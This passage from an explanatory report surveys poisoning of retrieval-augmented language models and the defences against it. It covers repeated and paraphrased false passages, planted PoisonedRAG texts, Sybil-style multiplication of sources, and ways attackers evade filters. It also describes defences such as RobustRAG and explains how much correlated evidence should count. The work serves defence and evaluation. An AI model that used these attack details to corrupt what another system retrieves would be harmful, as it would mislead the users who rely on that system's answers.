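| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

The result depended on how much the models read. When Llama-3.1-70B read only one or two passages, distinct passages persuaded it more than paraphrases did, but paraphrases became more persuasive as the number of passages grew. Repetition also mattered less when the model began with one passage on each side of the question. Repetition may therefore sway an agent less if it deliberately looks for opposing evidence, though Naphade found that paraphrases kept their advantage in some tests of smaller models.

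The different passages also varied in quality. An automatic rating classed about three quarters of the passages in the dataset as weak. A strong passage paraphrased ten times may reasonably persuade a reader more than several weak ones, so the results don't prove that the models counted paraphrases as separate sources.

*How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Models answered questions about fictional events, and neither copies nor paraphrases of a useful document significantly improved the answers. Documents of different kinds, such as a news story and a blog post, improved correctness by 17% to 47%. But none of the documents contradicted one another, so the models only had to find and understand the answer, not choose between conflicting claims. If a model has misunderstood a document,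 a different explanation might help it where a copy doesn't.

These results are fairly consistent. Repetition does the most harm when a model has little knowledge of its own and the repeated reports look separate because they carry different names or have been reworded. Models often discount exact repeats from one source, so testing only with those would make models look safer than they are.

### Errors a model already finds plausible

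A model's own memory can also look like a second confirmation. Suppose the training data contained an old misprint that gave 1878 as the year the bridge opened, and the model vaguely remembers that date. If it then retrieves a page with the same misprint, the page and the memory agree, but both come from one mistake.

Kawada and Kellis measured how much this kind of agreement matters in arithmetic. They ran each problem many times without outside help and noted the model's most common wrong answer. They then had a tool or a user suggest either that answer or a comparable wrong one. The nine models adopted their own usual error 65% to 99% of the time. Gemma-4-31B adopted only about 6% of the comparable errors, the lowest rate of the nine, but 65% of its own. Qwen3-4B adopted more than 90% of both kinds.

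The researchers describe the effect of a report with an equation, in which the odds compare the suggested answer with the right one:

log odds after = *w* × log odds before + push from the report

Under Bayes' rule, *w* is 1, so the model keeps its earlier opinion in full and adds the new evidence. In the nine models, *w* was between 0.20 and 0.65, so a report weakened the model's earlier opinion. For example, if a model puts the odds of a wrong answer at 1 to 100 and *w* is 0.3, those odds rise to about 1 to 4 before the report's evidence is added. Because *w* is above zero, an error that the model already considered likely keeps some of its advantage.

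In every model, *w* was lower when the answer came from a tool than when it came from a user. Models also accepted a user's number more readily when the user said a calculator had produced it. But the models had only the text as evidence, and anyone who can write in the user's part of the text can make that claim.

An error that matches a mistake the model would make on its own is much more dangerous than an arbitrary one. Many tests of faulty tools replace the right result with another number, so they may underestimate how often a model accepts a wrong answer it was already inclined to give.

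## RobustRAG: Byzantine fault tolerance applied to retrieved text

Most of the defences so far try to recognise bad evidence, for instance by its wording or its similarity to other reports, and they miss falsehoods that look ordinary. Engineers who build systems out of unreliable computers instead assume that some computers may return anything, including whatever does most harm, and design the system so that a limited number of them can't change the result. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, applied this idea to retrieved passages in a defence called RobustRAG.

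### The Byzantine generals

The word "Byzantine" comes from a puzzle that Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease published in 1982. A commander sends several lieutenants an order to attack or retreat, and the lieutenants then tell one another by messenger what order they received. Some of them, possibly including the commander, may be traitors, who can tell different people different things. The puzzle is to ensure that all the loyal lieutenants do the same thing, and that they obey the order if the commander is loyal.

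Three generals can't manage this if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells lieutenant A to attack, and lieutenant B tells A that the order was to retreat. Either B is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and A can't tell which. Since the commander may be loyal, A has to attack. By the same reasoning, B has to retreat if the commander says so, whatever A reports. A treacherous commander can therefore make A attack and B retreat.

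With a fourth general, the three lieutenants can follow the majority of the orders they received. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal one still has two true copies of the order and only one false copy. If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants compare the same three orders and so reach the same decision. In general, a group of n can tolerate f traitors only if

n ≥ 3f + 1

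Delays lead to the same limit. A computer that collects reports has to act on n − f of them, because the f faulty computers may never reply. But the missing reports may come from honest computers that are merely slow, in which case f of the reports it has are false. The honest reports then outnumber the false ones only if n − 2f > f, or n > 3f. This is why seven corrupt computers out of 21 were too many in the Chainlink example.

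Unforgeable signatures would solve the original puzzle, because A and B could show each other the commander's conflicting orders. But Xu and Ounis (2026) point out in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* that the limit of one third still applies when messages can arrive late.

### Why reading sources is a different task

Unlike the generals, an agent that reads ten passages is a single reader with no one to coordinate with, so an attacker gains nothing by telling different readers different things. If every honest passage supports the right answer, the agent only needs the honest passages to outnumber the false ones. It can therefore tolerate four false passages out of ten, while ten generals can tolerate only three traitors.

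In other respects the agent's task is harder. It has to find the true answer, whereas the loyal generals only need a common decision, and either decision will do if the commander is a traitor. Honest web pages can also be mistaken, irrelevant or worded differently, while loyal generals pass on exactly what they heard.

Xu and Ounis found an example of the difference in their own system, in which a committee of language models votes on scientific claims. Eight honest models voted 5 to 3 that the evidence was insufficient. Two dishonest models then sided with the three, and the system's tie-break rule settled the 5–5 tie in favour of the other verdict. Two dishonest models among ten is well within the Byzantine limit, yet the system issued a valid certificate for a verdict that most of the honest models had rejected. Xu and Ounis fixed this by requiring a lead of at least one vote.

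### Robust averages and panels of judges

Machine learning researchers took up the Byzantine problem because they often train a model on many computers at once. Each computer calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how to change the model's weights, and a central computer averages the gradients. One faulty computer can move that average as far as it likes. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, recount how researchers replaced the average with rules that a minority can't control. Krum, from 2017, picks a gradient that lies close to its neighbours, and the trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values. Another choice is the geometric median:

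geometric median = the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports

For single numbers this is the ordinary median, and it needs an honest majority in the same way.

Acharya and colleagues used the geometric median to combine scores from panels of language models that judge another model's answers on qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. Developers usually average these scores, so one failed judge can distort the result even without an attacker. The smallest judge in the study produced unreadable output on 33% of the multilingual prompts in one benchmark, and the scoring program turns such output into zeros.

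The experiments used 13 judges and corrupted up to half of the scores. The geometric median beat the average whenever the corruption pushed scores in a particular direction, by about 19% in one type of attack and by far more when the false scores were extreme. When the errors were only random noise, the average did slightly better.

Attackers can also defeat robust averages by sending false gradients that lie within the normal spread of the honest ones. Xu and Ounis conclude that a distance filter works only if false reports are further from the honest ones than the honest ones are from each other. Text often doesn't meet this condition, because two honest writers may describe the same event very differently, while a false report may differ from a true one by a single digit in a date.

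### How RobustRAG reads ten passages

In its basic form, RobustRAG first has the model answer the question ten times, using a different one of the ten passages each time. A false passage can therefore corrupt only one of the ten answers. If a passage is irrelevant, the model may reply "I don't know", and the system drops that reply.

RobustRAG then has to combine the remaining answers. A simple count doesn't work for free text, because "1887" and "The bridge opened in 1887" are different strings. Xiang and colleagues built two methods for this.

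The keyword method extracts the important words from each answer and counts how many answers contain each word. The system keeps the words whose counts reach a threshold and asks the model to answer the question from those words alone. Suppose six passages give 1887, one honest page has a misprint that gives 1878, and three are irrelevant. With the researchers' settings for short answers, a word must then appear in at least two of the seven answers, so the system drops 1878.

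The second method has the model compute probabilities for the next token separately for each passage, then adds them up. A probability can't exceed 1, so a planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the leading token's total from the honest passages is ahead by more than 1, a single planted passage can't displace it. For long answers, the system requires a larger lead, and if no token has one, it writes the token the model would have chosen without any passages.

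### What the certificate covers

Many defences that work against known attacks fail against new ones. Xiang and colleagues wanted a guarantee that didn't depend on the attack, so they assumed an attacker who knows the whole system and can plant a fixed number of passages with any content, at any rank.

An attacker can plant any text, but counting keywords limits its effect. In the bridge example, one planted passage could raise the count for 1878 from one to two, and both years would then reach the model. It could not add a year that no honest passage contains, because that year would appear only once. The certification program lists every set of keywords the attacker could produce and runs the model on each. It certifies the question only if the model answers correctly every time. If there are too many sets to check, it treats the question as a failure.

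Certified accuracy is the share of test questions that pass. Because the calculation requires the right answer and a set of clean passages, it measures a system's robustness on a test set. Users can't use it to check whether a single live answer is safe.

The guarantee also requires the useful passages to outnumber the false ones, and irrelevant passages don't help. If only three of ten retrieved passages contain the answer, two false ones may be tolerable, but a third would create a tie.

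### A vote among ten passages

A simple vote shows why such a guarantee is possible. Suppose seven passages support 1887, two support 1878, and one gives no answer. An attacker then replaces passages supporting 1887 with ones supporting 1878.

| Passages replaced | Votes for 1887 | Votes for 1878 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | 1887 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 1887 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1887 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 1878 |

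Each replacement takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the answer is safe, whatever the false passages contain, as long as the original lead is more than twice the number of replacements. The lead here is five, so the answer is safe against two replacements but not three.

This vote illustrates the principle but isn't RobustRAG's exact rule. RobustRAG does count votes on multiple-choice questions, but it assumes that planted passages replace the lowest-ranked ones. If the three lowest-ranked passages were the abstention and the two votes for 1878, three planted passages would leave seven votes against three, and the answer wouldn't change.

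Two replacements also cut the lead from five votes to one, so an agent that required a lead of three would decline to answer. RobustRAG certifies the answer but doesn't guarantee the size of the lead.

### Certified accuracy and its cost

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 recent news questions from RealtimeQA, 100 questions from Natural Questions and 50 short biography-writing tasks, with ten passages from Google Search for each question or biography. The table gives results for the keyword method, except in the multiple-choice row, which gives results for the vote. The figures are percentages of right answers, except for the biographies, which a language model scored out of 100. The certified figures allow for one planted passage.

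| Task | Model | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | Llama-2-7B | 79.0 | 78.0 | 69.0 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 80.4 | 76.4 | 69.6 |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | Llama-2-7B | 61.0 | 64.0 | 34.0 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 65.4 | 56.4 | 37.8 |
| Natural Questions | Llama-2-7B | 57.0 | 56.0 | 31.0 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 58.8 | 54.2 | 37.0 |
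| Biographies | Llama-2-7B | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 76.6 | 59.4 | 24.0 |

Certified accuracy is much higher for multiple choice than for short answers, probably because votes are easier to combine than words. Attacks can also fail on questions that aren't certified. When the researchers planted a PoisonedRAG text among the RealtimeQA passages, Llama-2-7B with the keyword method still answered 64% of short-answer questions correctly, the same as without an attack, while ordinary RAG fell to 9%. Its accuracy under the worst possible attack must therefore lie between the certified 34% and the 64% measured here.

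The guarantee weakens when the attacker can corrupt more passages or choose which one to corrupt. With three of ten passages corrupted, certified accuracy on multiple-choice questions was still above 50% for another model, Mistral-7B. With five corrupted, certified accuracy on the short-answer questions fell to zero, which is inevitable when uncorrupted passages are not a majority. Mistral-7B's certified accuracy on multiple choice fell from 71% to 59% when the attacker could alter any one passage instead of pushing out the lowest-ranked one.

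On clean data, Llama-2-7B lost almost nothing on questions, but GPT-3.5 lost 4 to 9 percentage points, and both models wrote noticeably worse biographies. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with RobustRAG, later found larger losses. GPT-4o-mini fell from 66.6% to 60.4% on Natural Questions and from 81 to 61.2 points on biographies.

Xiang and colleagues also report that RobustRAG takes 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. The slowdown is less than tenfold because each of the ten calls handles a short text.

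### When the attacker holds most of the passages

Counting can't help if most of the passages are false. PoisonedRAG's texts filled an average of 4.8 of the five retrieval places, so RobustRAG would have returned the false answer with almost unanimous support. Xiang and colleagues reply that it is difficult to push many pages into a search engine's top results, and they recommend a separate defence at the retrieval stage.

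*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) describes two such defences. RAGPart splits each document into fragments and averages their embeddings, so a fragment written to attract the retriever has less influence on the document's score. RAGMask hides one stretch of a document at a time. If the document's similarity to the question then drops sharply, it removes that stretch and ranks the document again. Both defences reduced the number of false documents retrieved. They would probably not have stopped the hot-dog hoax, because Germain's page needed no special text to reach the top.

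In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) instead filter the passages after retrieval. Their system retrieves 50 passages, groups them by meaning and keeps the largest group. It also removes passages whose opening closely repeats the question. On Natural Questions, this reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 3%. When the false texts were reworded, the success rate was 32%. Having a language model also compare each passage with its internal knowledge lowered that to 15%, but added at least 16 seconds per question. When the system retrieved only five passages, the attack succeeded 85% to 93% of the time. Bin Munir and colleagues suggest applying RobustRAG to the passages that remain after filtering, but they haven't tested the combination.

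ReliabilityRAG uses the search engine's ranking as evidence, on the assumption that an attacker finds it harder to reach first place than tenth. Like RobustRAG, it has the model answer from each passage separately. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system looks for the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages. The first model then reads the chosen passages together and writes the final answer.

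Shen and colleagues tested this with one planted instruction among ten passages. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on Natural Questions was 66.0% without an attack, 65.4% with the planted passage in tenth place and 59.6% with it in first place. So rank helps only if the search engine's ranking is trustworthy, and in a data void a false page can easily come first.

### Answers that need several passages

Suppose someone asks whether the railway bridge opened before the town hall, and one passage gives the bridge's opening date while another gives the hall's. A model that reads either passage alone can only answer "I don't know", so RobustRAG may drop both replies and have nothing to combine. Xiang and colleagues left such questions for later work and suggested splitting them into simpler ones, such as when each structure opened.

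The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Bin Munir and colleagues ran a simplified version of RobustRAG on HotpotQA, whose questions are meant to require several passages, and measured only 5% accuracy under attack. But a smaller run with the same setting gave 53.3%, and a better setting gave 66.7%. The researchers couldn't explain the gap and base no claim on the 5% figure.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, also tested RobustRAG on clean HotpotQA data. Mistral-7B scored 55% with ordinary RAG and 57% with RobustRAG, while Vicuna-7B fell from 55% to 44%. Vicuna's score dropped even more on Natural Questions, where one passage is usually enough, so the need for several passages doesn't explain its loss on HotpotQA. Perhaps the models could answer many HotpotQA questions from one passage or from memory.

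Tan and colleagues keep passages together in small groups. Their system takes eight passages, forms all 56 possible groups of three, and picks the group whose embedding is closest to more than half of the others. It then averages that group's embeddings and gives the result to the model. On HotpotQA with 20% of the passages poisoned, Mistral-7B gave the attacker's answer 3% of the time with this method and 24% with RobustRAG, but it also answered correctly less often, 37% of the time compared with 56%. With Vicuna, this method did better than RobustRAG on both measures.

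The benefit of reading passages together is clearer for long answers. ReliabilityRAG scored 80.1 on biographies with GPT-4o-mini and no attack, almost the same as ordinary RAG and 19 points above RobustRAG. With one planted passage it still scored at least 77.9.

### The honest outlier

A source can disagree with all the others because it has better information. For example, nine pages may describe a medicine as safe while a tenth reports that the manufacturer recalled it yesterday. RobustRAG is likely to drop the recall because it can't distinguish a single accurate page from a single false one.

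Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, raise this problem for teams of agents that each see different evidence. They point out that robust averages were designed for gradients. Computers that train on similar data should produce similar gradients, so one far from the rest is suspicious. But when each agent has different documents, an honest agent may be an outlier because it saw something the others did not.

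Xu and Ounis measured the problem in their committee of models. They represented each model's explanation as an embedding and rejected any that lay more than 0.65 radians (about 37 degrees) from the centre. A tenth of the honest explanations lay at least 0.99 radians away, so the filter would have rejected them, while 90% of the attacks designed to evade it fell inside the limit. With a stricter output format instead of free text, the spread of honest explanations shrank about twenty-fold and the attacks stood out. A stricter format may work for verdicts and dates, but it could also leave out the unusual detail that made a source valuable.

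Some newer methods make the problem worse. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model and measures how each passage changes that model's internal representation of the question. It then finds the geometric median of those changes and keeps only the passages closest to it, at most half of the total (rounded up). The paper's proof assumes that honest passages produce similar changes, which is untrue if one of them has unique information.

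ReliabilityRAG handles some honest outliers better because it removes passages that contradict others, not passages that merely differ from them. It could keep a page that adds a new side effect to a list, but it would probably still remove the recall notice, because the notice contradicts the nine pages that describe the medicine as safe. An agent could instead investigate every serious minority report, but that would risk false uncertainty.

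### When the passages share an origin

RobustRAG's certificate covers a fixed number of corrupted passages, but an attacker may be able to corrupt several passages through one source. In the vote of 7 to 2, suppose that four of the seven passages reprint the same news-agency story. If someone falsifies that story before the newspapers copy it, all four votes change and the result becomes 3 to 6, even though the vote could withstand two replaced passages. Isolating the passages doesn't help, because the newspapers copied the story before the system retrieved anything.

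More readers don't help either if they all read the same material. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) points out that agents with the same corrupted context can together amplify its errors. Its defence converts the retrieved text into structured claims before any agent can act on it, and limits what each agent may read and pass on. The conversion removes hidden instructions and persuasive wording, but a false date can survive it.

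Models that work separately may still make the same mistakes. Acharya and colleagues found that failures in their panels of judges had a correlation of 0.45 to 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the judges always fail together. They extended their error bound to account for this correlation. The methods for retrieved text described here do not adjust for copied passages in this way, so an operator would have to group related passages before counting them.

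### Where the certified figures stand

The later methods also come with mathematical guarantees, but they guarantee different things.

| Method | What the proof guarantees | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | The answer to a certified test question stays right | No more planted passages than the certificate allows for |
| ReliabilityRAG | The chosen passages are very probably all honest, if there are enough of them | At most a fifth of the passages are corrupted, and the contradiction checker rarely errs |
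| PRA-RAG | The combined embedding moves no further than a calculated limit | More than half of the groups contain no false passage |
| RAGSentinel | The filter passes on only honest passages | Fewer than half are corrupted, and the false ones are clearly separated from the honest ones |

PRA-RAG's condition can fail with only two false passages. With eight passages in groups of three, one false passage leaves 35 of the 56 groups clean, but two leave only 20, which is less than half. The guarantee also allows wrong answers, because it only limits how far the embedding can move. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions under a PoisonedRAG attack, that limit averaged 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. Two passages that differ only in whether a bridge opened in 1887 or 1878 would probably be much closer than that.

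Of these four methods, only RobustRAG has a guarantee about the answer itself. With one planted passage among ten, its certified accuracy is 69% to 71% on multiple-choice news questions, 31% to 38% on short-answer news questions and 26% to 37% on Natural Questions, depending on the model and the method of combining answers. Those models are several generations old, and a current model might score higher with RobustRAG because certification depends on how reliably the model can extract the answer from a single passage.

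## How much agreement should count when sources are related

A voting defence such as RobustRAG can allow for copied passages only if the operator groups them before counting, and the operator must still decide how much weight to give each group. Five newspapers that print the same agency story provide about as much evidence as one. Five reporters who attend the same press conference provide more evidence than one, because each may catch something another misheard, but less than five independent reporters, because they all depend on what the speaker said. The mathematics of such cases dates from the 1980s. In 2026 two studies applied it to language models, using invented cases with known answers.

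### Experts who make the same mistakes

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. Suppose k experts estimate the same quantity. Their errors follow a normal distribution with the same variance v, and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of v[1 + (k − 1)ρ] ÷ k. The average of n independent estimates has an error variance of v ÷ n. As *Why Are Experts Correlated?* explains, Clemen and Winkler looked for the n that makes the two equal:

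n = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent reports. Adding more hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent reports can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 2 in this case.

| Error correlation | 2 reports | 10 reports | 100 reports | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
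| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

With a correlation of only 0.1 between them, ten reports are worth about five independent ones. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, call the result surprising, because an extra expert whose views correlate with the others' usually adds very little. At a correlation of 0.5, the tenth report adds only as much as 0.02 of an independent report.

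The correlation in the formula is between the sources' errors. Accurate sources agree most of the time because they are right, so an agent can't infer the correlation from their agreement. Measuring it requires comparing the sources on questions with known answers. The 13 judges that Acharya and colleagues tested had failures with a correlation of about 0.5, so by the formula they would be worth about two independent judges. This is a rough estimate, because the formula assumes normally distributed errors and the judges' failures were binary.

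### Juries that see the same evidence

According to the 18th-century Condorcet jury theorem, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right if each juror is right more than half the time and the jurors err independently. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, objected that real jurors all see the same evidence. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, every juror may draw the same wrong conclusion from it.

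In their model, jurors interpret the evidence independently, and each is more likely than not to reach the best interpretation. The majority of a large jury will therefore almost certainly reach it. But the best interpretation of misleading evidence is wrong, so as the jury grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

For example, suppose 12 jurors see the same evidence, which points the wrong way in 10% of cases, and each juror interprets it correctly 70% of the time. Guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, and all 12 jurors vote guilty. The probability of guilt is then 90.0%, and adding jurors can't raise it above 90%. If a court requires 95%, even a unanimous "ten-million-member jury" could not justify a conviction. If each juror instead had independent evidence and were right 70% of the time, 12 guilty votes would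 make the probability of guilt 99.996%.

Repeated sampling has the same limit, because ten answers based on the same passages are like the votes of ten such jurors.

### One party under many names

Both of these results assume that the reader knows how many experts or jurors there are. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, studied networks in which one party can pretend to be many. These networks store copies of files on strangers' computers, so that a dishonest stranger can't destroy the only copy. But the computers can identify each other only by the names they present, so an attacker who uses ten names may end up holding all ten copies of a file. Douceur called this a Sybil attack, and showed that without a trusted authority to certify identities, it is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

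One partial remedy is to make every newcomer solve a difficult computing puzzle, so that each extra name requires computing work. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can still hold ten names. The network must also set all the puzzles at the same time, or the attacker can solve them one after another and collect names indefinitely. Another remedy is to admit anyone whom enough existing members vouch for. An attacker who already controls that many names can then vouch for an unlimited number of new ones, much as the invented papers in POTEMKIN cited one another.

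These attacks weaken Byzantine fault tolerance. Suppose a system can survive the corruption of a third of its names. If each corrupt party can use ten names, the system can survive the corruption of only a thirtieth of its parties.

Certification has practical problems too. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that the authority must make sure each party gets exactly one identity, usually through manual or in-person checks. Nobody does this for websites, and one person can register many. Even perfect certificates would not be enough for an agent that weighs evidence, because five newspapers certified as having different owners might still have copied the same story.

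### A report that adds nothing

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, therefore defines the problem by information instead of identity. Let Θ be the unknown fact, R the reports an agent already has and Z a new report. Z is an "epistemic Sybil" if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much Z reduces uncertainty about Θ, on average, for someone who already knows R. It is zero exactly when Z could never change the posterior. The wording of Z, its author and the author's motives make no difference, so even an honest reprint is an epistemic Sybil if the agent already has the original. The same reprint may add a great deal if the agent doesn't.

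Bara then shows that processing evidence can't create more of it. Suppose several writers date a railway bridge from the same entry in the railway company's register, and have no other information about the date. Someone who had the entry would learn nothing more about the date from their articles. The entry is therefore worth as much as the entry and all the articles together, and the articles alone can't be worth more than that:

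I(Θ; all the articles) ≤ I(Θ; the register entry)

This follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. It limits how much evidence the articles can provide in total, but a second article can still be useful. If the handwriting in the register is hard to read, the second writer may correct the first writer's misreading. The inequality assumes that the writers add no information of their own. A language model that summarises the entry may add or correct something from its training data, and its weights are then a further source of evidence.

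The third result is a limit on what an agent can learn from the text of the reports. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and two reports that are each right 70% of the time both support it. If the second is a copy of the first, it adds nothing and the posterior is 0.70. If the two are independent, Bayes' rule gives 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845. The agent sees the same reports in both cases, so it has to give the same probability in both. Any probability it gives will be off by at least 0.072, half the gap between the two posteriors, in one of the cases.

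An agent can make a reasonable guess if it knows how common copying is. If half of all second reports are copies, the posterior in this example is about 0.75. That is closer to 0.70 than to 0.845 because copies always agree, while independent reports of this quality agree only 58% of the time, so agreement is a sign of copying. Bara acknowledges that similar wording can also be a clue. But such guesses are right only on average, and an attacker can create a case where they are wrong.

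### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Bara tested the theory with more than 20,000 calls to a small Haiku-class model from Anthropic. The model read memos about invented companies and estimated each company's quarterly revenue. Each memo gave one part of the revenue directly, another as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over the previous quarter, so the model had to calculate the total. Bara also made each memo's figures slightly wrong, so an estimate could be off because of the memo, the model's arithmetic or both.

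A formula that assumed independent readings combined up to 32 readings of the same memo into one revenue estimate with a 95% interval. The interval contained the true revenue for 94.0% of 300 companies with one reading, but for only 26.3% with 32. The interval kept narrowing as if each reading were new evidence, but the estimates barely improved.

In another test, Bara kept the number of readings at 16 and varied the number of separate memos about each company. The same formula's intervals contained the true revenue 40.0% of the time with one memo and 92.7% of the time with 16. The problem was therefore the shared memo, not the large number of readings.

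With a correction for the shared memo, 85% to 94% of intervals contained the truth. Most of the remaining shortfall apparently arose because the model repeated its own mistakes. Its errors on two readings of the same memo had a correlation of about 0.72. A formula that also allowed for this correlation almost exactly reached the intended share, with 94.0% to 95.3% of intervals containing the truth. Bara decided to test this second correction only after the first had fallen short, but estimated the correlation from 100 other companies.

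Under Clemen and Winkler's formula, Bara's estimates imply that 32 readings would be worth about 2.8 independent reports if they shared only the memo. With the repeated mistakes included, they are worth about 1.2.

The figure of 0.72 comes from one small model and one kind of document, so it won't apply everywhere. A stronger model would make fewer arithmetic mistakes, so a second reading would have less to correct. Either way, running an agent many times on one document is a poor substitute for finding another document.

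Bara also tested a program that tries to count sources by grouping reports with similar explanations. Bara took four readings from either one memo or four, then separately replaced their explanations with standard text in either similar or different words. Different wording raised the average number of groups by 1.43. Using four memos instead of one raised it by 0.04, too little to distinguish from chance. The design partly explains the second result, because the replacement text contained nothing from the memos that the program could use to identify their origin. Thorough rewriting can defeat such a program, as it can the detectors for copied news.

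### Three reports from one source

The memo experiment concerned numbers, but agents often have to judge whether a claim is true. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* covers yes-or-no questions and calculates the exact posterior for different degrees of dependence. Each case has a hidden fact and two sources that each issue three reports. A source can be wrong about the fact, which tends to make all three of its reports wrong. A report can also misstate what its source believes, independently of the other reports.

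The researchers varied the balance between these two kinds of error but kept every report right 65% of the time. They measured dependence as the correlation in correctness between two reports from the same source. At a dependence of 0, the source is always right and each report independently has a 35% chance of misstating it. At a dependence of 1, the source is right 65% of the time and every report copies it exactly.

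The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth. To calculate the posterior, we start at even odds and multiply by the likelihood ratio for a single report, about 1.86, raised to the power of that number.

| Dependence | Chance that the source is right | Worth in independent reports | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.00 | 86.5% |
| 0.3 | 74.9% | 1.70 | 74.1% |
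| 0.6 | 68.8% | 1.27 | 68.8% |
| 1 | 65.0% | 1.00 | 65.0% |

The first row matches the earlier calculation for three independent reports. At a dependence of 0.3, the second and third reports together add only 0.7 of a report. The posterior is then 74.1%, and further reports from the same source cannot raise it above 74.9%, the chance that the source is right. Dietrich and List found the same kind of limit for juries.

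Clemen and Winkler's formula gives 1.88 and 1.36 for the two middle rows. These values are slightly too high because errors on yes-or-no questions don't follow a normal distribution. At a dependence of 0.3, using the formula would raise the posterior by about two percentage points, which is small compared with the 12-point difference between treating the reports as independent and treating them correctly.

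Dependence doesn't matter when a source's reports disagree. Two yes reports and one no report together count as exactly one yes at every level of dependence below 1. An agent therefore risks overcounting only when the reports agree.

### Telling a model to count each source once

Four models were given 2,976 of these cases. The prompts stated the starting probability, the error rates and which reports shared a source, which was enough to calculate the exact answer. One version of the prompt also told the model to use only the earliest report from each source and to count it once. The table shows results for a dependence of 0, where reports share a source but err independently. The errors are typical (root-mean-square) distances from the exact posterior, in percentage points.

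| Model | Answers that matched the rule | Error without the instruction | Error with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 744 of 744 | 0.5 | 21 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 744 of 744 | 0 | 21 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 727 of 744 | 12 | 21 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 165 of 744 | 28 | 25 |

Opus and Sol had already weighed the evidence almost perfectly. They then followed the instruction exactly and ignored four of the six reports, even though those four contained real information.

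Haiku tended to give agreeing reports too much weight, and the effect of the instruction depended on how closely related the reports were. When the three reports from each source were exact copies, Haiku counted them as 2.9 reports instead of one. The instruction reduced its error in those cases from 18 points to 3. Haiku followed the instruction about equally often whether the reports were copies or independent, so the effect differed because the instruction suited some cases better than others.

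Luna often repeated the starting probability regardless of the reports. It also largely failed to follow the instruction, matching the rule's answer in only one of the 415 cases at a dependence of 0 where that answer differed from the starting probability. Its answers improved anyway, perhaps because it repeated the starting probability less often. The models that followed the instruction more closely benefited less from it, so an operator who checked only whether they followed it would have misjudged which ones it helped most.

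A gentler note did almost no harm. It explained that copies add nothing, that other reports from the same source add an amount that depends on how they arose, and that the model should avoid counting too much or too little. Across the four models and four levels of dependence, the note raised the mean squared error by at most 0.0002, while the instruction to count once raised it by as much as 0.0441. However, when the reports were copies, the note helped Haiku much less than that instruction did.

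In a later test, the researchers withheld most of the exact error rates and described the dependence between sources in words. Opus then came within 0.001 of the exact posterior in only 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, compared with all 998 for both when they had the numbers. Their good results therefore depended heavily on information that agents on the open web usually lack.

An operator can still find out whether an instruction helps. The researchers suggest running the model with and without it on questions with known answers, then comparing the Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. The operator doesn't need to know how dependent the sources are, but has to repeat the test when the model or the prompt changes.

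### Four ways to weigh the reports

The earlier vote on a bridge's opening date shows how much the choice of rule matters. Seven passages give 1887 and two give 1878. Four of the seven reprint the same agency story. Suppose the two years start at even odds and each passage is right 65% of the time. In the last column, someone has falsified the agency story, so all four reprints now give 1878.

| Rule | Probability of 1887, honest story | Probability of 1887, falsified story |
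|---|---|---|
| Count every passage | 95.7% | 13.5% |
| Discount the reprints, with a correlation of 0.6 | 81.8% | 43.4% |
| Count the agency story once | 77.5% | 50.0% |

An agent can count every report as separate evidence without knowing where the reports came from, but this is correct only if their errors are independent. Copies make the agent too confident in whatever they support, so an attacker can make it doubt one accurate report by adding many copies of a false one.

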